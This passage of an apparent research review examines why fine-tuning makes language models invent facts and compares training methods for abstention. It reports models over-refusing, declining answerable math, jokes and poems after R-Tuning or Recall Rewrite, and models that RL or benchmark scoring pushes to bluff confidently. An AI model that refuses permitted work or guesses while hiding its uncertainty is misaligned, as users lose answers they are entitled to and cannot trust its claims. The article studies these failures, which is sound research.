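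The benefit was smaller on ordinary training data. The researchers trained the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. On known facts, SFT ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any of the runs, self-distillation 1.7 points below and attention-only training 0.9 points below. But SFT had reached that high partway through its own run, and it ended only 2.6 points below where it began, a difference of about six of the test's 229 questions. Ordinary instruction data seems to cause far less forgetting than a training set in which half the facts are unknown.

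### Bluffing and forgetting as different problems

Kaplan and colleagues also consider a behavioral explanation, which they trace partly to Schulman, that SFT teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows. They reason that if this were so, unknown facts should do similar damage whatever the names look like. Unknown facts with random identifiers as names did almost no damage, which they count as evidence against this explanation.

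The result counts against one version of the bluffing argument, in which a habit of guessing makes the model fail to use facts it still has. But it provides little evidence about the version Schulman and Goldberg proposed, which is about questions the model could never answer. This is because Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model got right before fine-tuning.

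A model can keep all its old facts and still invent an answer to every question beyond them. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the copy that always answers gets all 60 known questions right and about 39 of the 40 unknown ones wrong, yet by this definition it doesn't hallucinate.

In the control run without unknown facts, the model may also have learned to answer every question, because each training example gave a specific answer and none said "I don't know". Its score of 95.8 percent on known facts can't show whether this happened.

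Kang and colleagues' account is also behavioral, but it makes a different prediction from the one Kaplan and colleagues tested. The model should give the fallback answer to unfamiliar questions and still answer familiar ones from memory. Training on a million facts about random identifiers could therefore leave the answer for Milan intact and still teach the model to guess about other unfamiliar names. Interference explains why training on Bergadena damages the answer for Milan, which Kang and colleagues' account does not. Both accounts can be right because they explain different errors.

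Much of the accuracy loss that Gekhman and colleagues found is probably forgetting, since it included facts the model had known very well. The "I don't know" experiment does not separate forgetting from learned bluffing, because the new labels removed both the new facts and the examples of answering unknown questions.

A better test would train separate models on realistic names, on identifiers and on known facts only, then ask each about real places absent from its training data and count how often it abstains. The test would also show how the repairs affect bluffing. Self-distillation may do little to reduce it, because it keeps the model close to a copy that has just been trained on examples that always give an answer.

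### Copying a model that knows more

Schulman's prediction that a small model would make up more facts after training on ChatGPT's output is a special case of the bluffing argument. Gekhman and colleagues list *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, among the works that raise this possibility.

A good test of the prediction changes what the demonstrator knows and keeps the student the same. Gekhman and colleagues describe such an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on text from either a pre-trained model or a version of it that could look up information. The model trained on text from the second source was less factual, even though that source had more facts available. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to new facts in the retrieved material.

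Kang and colleagues found a similar effect in reward models. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B to score biographies and plot summaries, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. One version learned from texts by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and the other from texts by Llama 2 7B itself. An automatic fact checker supplied the correct scores for both.

GPT-3.5's texts can contain true claims that Llama 2 cannot verify. The reward model trained on these texts learned to give such claims high scores, and it greatly overrated texts about unfamiliar subjects. The reward model trained on Llama 2's own texts did not, because what Llama 2 wrote about unfamiliar subjects was usually wrong and got low scores.

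The difference carried over to RL. Models trained with either judge made about the same number of true claims, but those trained with the judge that had learned from GPT-3.5 made many more false ones. With the better judge, models also learned to leave out details they didn't know. For the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, a model trained only with SFT described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the better judge wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

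These experiments support the direction of Schulman's prediction, but they don't show how large the effect is when a company trains a new model on another model's answers. A modern student may know nearly as much as its teacher, and it may see the same fact often enough to learn it properly. The experiments also don't test Goldberg's further prediction that the student will copy refusals to questions it could have answered. At least one company has acted on the concern. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta tried to keep Llama 3's fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training.

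### Two objections from Goldberg's readers

The experiments partly support one reader's objection that SFT can add missing facts by changing all of a model's parameters. Gekhman and colleagues trained their model this way, and it eventually learned every fact in the training set, but in doing so it lost some of its existing knowledge.

The same reader wondered whether LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, would do better. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, LoRA preserved slightly more old knowledge, with accuracy between 81 and 83 percent, compared with 78 percent for full training. Kang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and their models still fell back on the answers from unfamiliar examples. Self-distillation supports the objection more strongly because it shows that fine-tuning can add facts with little forgetting, although it adds only the facts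 in the training data.

The other objection was based on InstructGPT making up facts less often after SFT than before it or after further RL. The supporting figure combines models of different sizes. Another reader said that SFT did better than RL on this measure only in the largest model, and that this advantage was smaller than RL's advantages in following instructions.

The tasks gave the model the text to base its answers on, so Goldberg's argument does not apply to them. This may explain the improvement over base models, because SFT can teach a model to stick to the text when the facts are in the prompt.

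The comparison with RL is a bigger problem for Goldberg, who expected made-up answers to receive bad scores in the long run. They will only if the judge catches them, and labelers can miss invented details. Kang and colleagues' results show the same weakness. Their models kept guessing when abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, and they made more false claims when the reward model had learned to treat claims it could not check as true.

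## Training a model to say that it does not know

John Schulman proposed using both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) to address bluffing. According to The Decoder, he wanted demonstrations to include answers that express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. A model can learn these phrases by copying them, but not when to use them, so he left that to RL. SFT has to come first because RL cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never says it.

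Schulman thought this would be fairly straightforward for short questions, since models seem able to estimate whether they know a simple answer. Long answers are harder because few are entirely wrong. A 100-line program, for example, may contain a single error. OpenAI's reward model at the time learned from rankings, and Schulman said it gave no useful signal of how much more correct one answer was than another. Such a model scores each answer, but the score reflects how reliably people prefer the answer, not how accurate it is.

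SFT can do more than Schulman's division suggests. In Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment, SFT alone taught a model when to abstain, because "I don't know" appeared in the demonstrations only where the model lacked the answer. To write such demonstrations, developers first have to find out what the model knows.

### Writing refusals where the model fails

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, trains a model to say "I don't know" in response to whole questions. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of it as a baseline in *TruthRL*. They had a model answer every training question 256 times at a temperature of 0.6. If all 256 answers were wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". Then they trained the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Meta had a similar aim when it tried to keep Llama 3's fine-tuning examples in line with its pre-training.

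Counting a question as known after one right answer in 256 is lenient, because a model guessing blindly among 50 equally likely answers would almost certainly be right at least once. The training would then still reward a guess. At a temperature of 0.6 the guesses vary less, so lucky guesses are rarer, but some bluffing examples probably remain.

This training can also make a model refuse questions it could answer. Before R-Tuning on factual questions, the model solved 83 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. Afterward, it declined to answer 91 percent of them.

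### Fitting the answer to the model

A long answer usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so refusing the whole question withholds the facts it does know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compare methods that change the content of the demonstrations instead. They used 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers, to train Qwen3-4B, a small base model.

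For prompts that require factual knowledge, FLAME, by Lin and colleagues (2024), replaces the human answer with one the base model wrote after seeing a few examples of the format. It keeps the human answers for other tasks, such as summarizing. The replacement is meant to stop the training answers from going beyond what the model knows, but a base model also makes things up, and FLAME then trains it on those inventions. Becker and colleagues tried to fix this with Evidence Rewrite, which checks the model's answer against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims.

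UNIT, by Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), splits the human answer into claims and removes those the model gives a low probability. This takes little compute, but a claim's probability also depends on its wording and position in the text.

Recall Rewrite, the main proposal by Becker and colleagues, tests each claim by asking about it. A helper model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, does everything except answer the questions:

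1. The helper splits the human answer into single claims and marks those that require knowledge. Opinions and conclusions drawn from the prompt always stay.
2. For each marked claim, it writes five different questions that the claim would answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice, at a temperature of 0.5.
4. The helper labels each of the ten answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
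5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one.
6. The helper rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

The limit on contradictions makes this test much stricter than R-Tuning's. A model that guesses blindly will sometimes give the right answer, but it will contradict the claim on nearly every question.

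About 21 percent of the claims that required knowledge failed the test. One was the correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model answered 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The helper deleted the sentence and kept the rest of the answer. When a user asked which song some lyrics came from, the human answer correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. The base model named a U2 song every time, so the whole answer became a refusal.

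Some deletions were mistakes. One deleted claim was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, and all five questions about it asked for both the city and the year. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city on three of the questions, so the claim failed. Another claim with the same information passed because its questions were worded differently.

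The helper model cost about $44 for the whole dataset. At that rate, a million demonstrations would cost around $13,000, plus the computation for the base model's answers. Becker and colleagues describe the method as more of a diagnostic tool than a way to build large datasets.

### Better-supported answers, and fewer of them

The researchers tested the trained models on two sets of 500 prompts. One set, WildHalu, covers real people, places, products and other things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The other consists of requests for biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page. Software split the answers into claims and checked them against Google results or Wikipedia.

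| Training | WildHalu: claims supported | Supported claims, total | Refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Supported claims, total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

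Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable answers, but on the biographies it produced only half as many true claims as ordinary SFT. UNIT improved reliability on both sets with almost no loss of true claims. UNIT may be the better choice for a user who wants information and can check it.

Becker and colleagues also report a score that treats every refusal as a perfect answer. On the biographies, it rises from 34 with ordinary SFT to 76 with Recall Rewrite. The Recall Rewrite model refused 252 of the 500 prompts, all of which count as perfect, and the biographies it did write average about 52.

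Most of those refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40 percent of the ordinary SFT model's claims were true. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the ordinary model described a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. The Recall Rewrite model made more unnecessary refusals on WildHalu. It declined to describe Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were correct.

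False refusals were more common in a test that mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones about invented things. In one part, the Recall Rewrite model refused 79 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51 percent for ordinary SFT. But the reported precision implies that it also refused about 47 percent of the answerable ones, compared with 24 percent for ordinary SFT.

The model even refused to write jokes and poems, which require little factual knowledge. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the helper had replaced 302 answers with refusals, including the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" In seven cases the helper refused although every claim had passed, and in 114 cases at most a quarter of the claims that required knowledge had failed.

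The refusals also seem to account for much of the method's success. As part of a separate test of different filter settings, the researchers trained with the standard filter but only 100 refusals. The share of supported claims was then 43.9 percent in the biographies, slightly below UNIT's 45.1, and 82.8 percent on WildHalu, slightly above UNIT's 81.2. Removing unknown claims from answers therefore helps, but the large gain on biographies appeared only with the larger number of refusals.

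### Varying the share of known claims

These methods differ in other ways besides how well they fit the model's knowledge, so Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The base model knew all of the claims that required knowledge in one set, half of them in another and none in the third.

| Known claims | Claims per training answer | WildHalu: claims supported | Refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Refusals |
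|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that more known claims make a model more factual. The table supports this only for the step from 50 to 100 percent. If every unknown claim did equal harm, the middle row would fall halfway between the others.

The way the researchers built the sets may explain this result. They applied the ratio within each answer, so nearly every answer in the 50 percent set still asserts something the model doesn't know. Both of the lower sets therefore train the model to keep writing when it reaches an unfamiliar fact. In the 100 percent set, unfamiliar facts appear only with refusals. The refusal counts fit this explanation. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the model trained on the 100 percent set refused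 214 biographies, while the other two refused 13 and 4. As in Kang and colleagues' experiments, the model's behavior seems to depend on how the training data handles unfamiliar material.

If so, removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. But about 79 percent of the claims in the original dataset were already known, and the test includes no share of known claims between 50 and 100 percent, so it can't show how thorough a filter has to be.

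Answer length complicates the comparison, because unknown claims were rarer and the training sets that relied on them had shorter answers. On WildHalu, the reported totals imply that the model trained without known claims made about 12 checkable claims per answer, while the other two made about 16. A shorter answer can be limited to the safest facts, so the last row may understate the harm. The difference between the first two rows is harder to attribute to length. Some of it probably comes from refusals, since a model that declines questions about the most obscure subjects is left with easier ones. The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset.

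### When a guess pays

SFT can only show a model examples of abstaining, whereas RL can put a price on a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

This is more than 0 only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
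|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". In the earlier example with 100 questions, the copy that always answers gets 60.8 right, and the model that answers only what it knows gets 60. A developer who counts only right answers would choose the copy, despite its 39 wrong answers. The copy's guesses have a 2 percent chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/49 of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order. When the model has a reasonable hunch, it takes a larger penalty to discourage guessing.

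Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmark scoring explains much of the bluffing that survives training. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an answer with invented details may still score higher than "I don't know". A model that never bluffs will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Adding a few tests for made-up facts won't change this as long as the main rankings reward guessing.

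They propose that the main benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, which is the formula above solved for the penalty. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but the formula gives 3.) Some exams for people already work this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine.

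Stating the threshold matters because users want different amounts of caution. When the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating it lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting its answers, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. Developers can test for this by raising the threshold and checking that the error rate falls.

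*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also explains why a base model makes things up before any of this training. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This limit depends on the model matching the probabilities of its training text, and later training can change that. Vempala said in a talk of the same name that later training could in principle reduce made-up answers to zero.

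Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks is theoretical. They didn't test whether different benchmarks would lead developers to build different models, and developers can already choose a training reward that differs from the benchmark score. Researchers can more easily test how a reward without a penalty for wrong answers affects a model.

### RL that teaches bluffing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition math problems. A right answer scored 1 and everything else scored 0. They then gave the models problems that were unsolvable because a necessary fact was missing or the conditions contradicted each other. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

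All four models became less willing to decline unsolvable problems after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30 percent of them in one test before RL and 8 percent afterward. In one problem, the solver has to find which number was erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. The researchers removed the information that the numbers start at 1. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and gave an answer.

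The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" scored a point. On their own test of unsolvable problems, the same model's refusal rate rose from 2 to 90 percent. Two of the other models improved almost as much, but the smallest still refused only 1 percent of the problems and needed a larger share of unsolvable problems in training. Accuracy on ordinary math fell slightly in most cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 90 to 85 percent on grade-school problems and from 57 to 50 percent on problems from a harder contest.

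The effect carried over to factual questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99 percent of these, up from 9 percent. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But they tested answerable questions only in math, so the results don't show whether the model had become more discerning or had started to decline factual questions in general. The second possibility is realistic, since the R-Tuning model refused most grade-school math.

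An unsolvable problem is also different from one that a particular model can't solve. Under this reward, "I don't know" still scores 0 on every solvable problem, the same as a wrong answer. Abstaining therefore has a higher expected score only if the model thinks the problem is more likely to be unsolvable than its best answer is to be right. On a hard but solvable problem, guessing is still better.

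OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the training problems to make them unsolvable, but two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13 percent of the rewrites were faulty. Some of the faulty ones were still solvable, so the training sometimes rewarded the model for giving up on them.

### Rewards for abstaining

Wei and colleagues tested the scoring rule with a penalty of 1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They used GRPO for the RL runs. The results below are for the released assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, with no documents to consult.

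| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| RL, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| RL, abstaining scores between right and wrong | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

After SFT on correct answers, the model never abstained, which is consistent with the bluffing argument, and its accuracy also fell. RL without a reward for abstaining gave the most right answers but also removed abstention. With the three-level score, the model gave slightly fewer right answers than before training, and 28 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions.

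Because GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, the same score for "I don't know" can encourage abstention on one question and discourage it on another. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If both score −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from them. If "I don't know" scores 0, it is above the average of −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to say it. On a question the model often gets right, the average is above 0, so abstaining becomes less likely. The answers sampled during RL can therefore show which questions the model can answer, without a separate test beforehand.

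Wei and colleagues also tried adding such a test. They gave a full point for abstaining on questions the model had failed 256 times before training, but this made the results slightly worse. They suggest that the test was out of date, because the model's knowledge changes as it trains.

The size of the reward for abstaining matters in roughly the way the formula predicts. If abstaining scores $a$ points, a right answer 1 and a wrong one −1, answering pays when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. In this experiment, the model had retrieved documents to work from:

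| Points for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

From the second row to the third, the model gave 6.1 fewer right answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 63 percent of the questions it newly declined, which is within the 50 to 75 percent range where it should be. Between the first two rows, the figure is only about 13 percent, although it should be between 25 and 50. The model trained with −0.5 was evidently answering some questions that it had too little chance of getting right, even for that reward.

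Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 points is the best choice for abstaining. But they judge the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the same rule the second model was trained on. If the evaluation also gave half a point for abstaining, the third model would beat the second by about 52 to 49. The right number of points depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

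Without documents, a Qwen model trained with R-Tuning scored slightly higher than one trained with the three-level score on two of the other three question sets, mostly by answering very few questions. But on the math problems that the R-Tuning model had refused, the model trained with the three-level score abstained on only 2.7 percent and solved 84.6 percent.

### Rewards for stated confidence

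A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a probability $q$ that the answer is right. Its reward was

$$\text{reward} = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

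If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p - p\,(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The derivative of the average reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best choice is $q = p$. The average reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. If a blind guess has a 2 percent chance of being right, the model gains almost nothing on average by stating 2 percent confidence, and loses about 0.77 points on average by stating 90 percent.

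Some ways of grading probabilities favor wrong answers. Suppose the reward were 1 point for a correct answer plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, stated with 50 percent confidence, would earn an average of $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0 percent confidence, would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving false answers. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

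The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and left out some of the necessary paragraphs. They compared their reward with ordinary RL, which rewards only correct answers. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1 percent with the new reward and 63.0 percent with ordinary RL. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with ordinary RL.

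The second gap is what a model would have if it always claimed to be certain and was right 63 percent of the time. Its confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, ordinary RL left a gap of 0.46, larger than the base model's 0.40. The new reward reduced the gap to 0.21, so the model was still badly overconfident or underconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

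Damani and colleagues did not train the model to abstain, but an application can hide any answer whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold, and can change the threshold without retraining the model. This would give users the adjustable caution that Kalai and colleagues want, provided the stated confidence is reliable on the users' questions.

Becker and colleagues gave their 500 biography prompts to successive published versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model refused 9 prompts after SFT, 200 after training on preference pairs and 229 after RL. The share of supported claims rose from 31 to 46 to 52 percent. Training after SFT can therefore teach a model to decline, as Schulman hoped, although most of the change here came from preference pairs rather than RL.

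### Errors in current commercial models

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models from four large developers without web search. One test has 500 everyday choices in which the obvious option can't work. A similar question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to get there too.

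| Model family | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.6% |
| GPT | 8.8% |
| Claude | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | 36.4% |

In a second test, the models had to decide which of two similar scientists fitted a description. They answered wrongly 2.5 to 37 percent of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A method that tests each fact separately, such as Recall Rewrite, would count these facts as known and would not prevent such errors.

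These rates are weak evidence of how often the models bluff in normal use, because the researchers designed the questions to mislead. The models also had to choose one of two options, so the tests don't measure how often they would abstain if they could. The rates also don't show which kind of training works best. A low error rate could come from broader pre-training, better demonstrations, a penalty for wrong answers or longer reasoning, and the companies have not published enough about their training to separate these causes.
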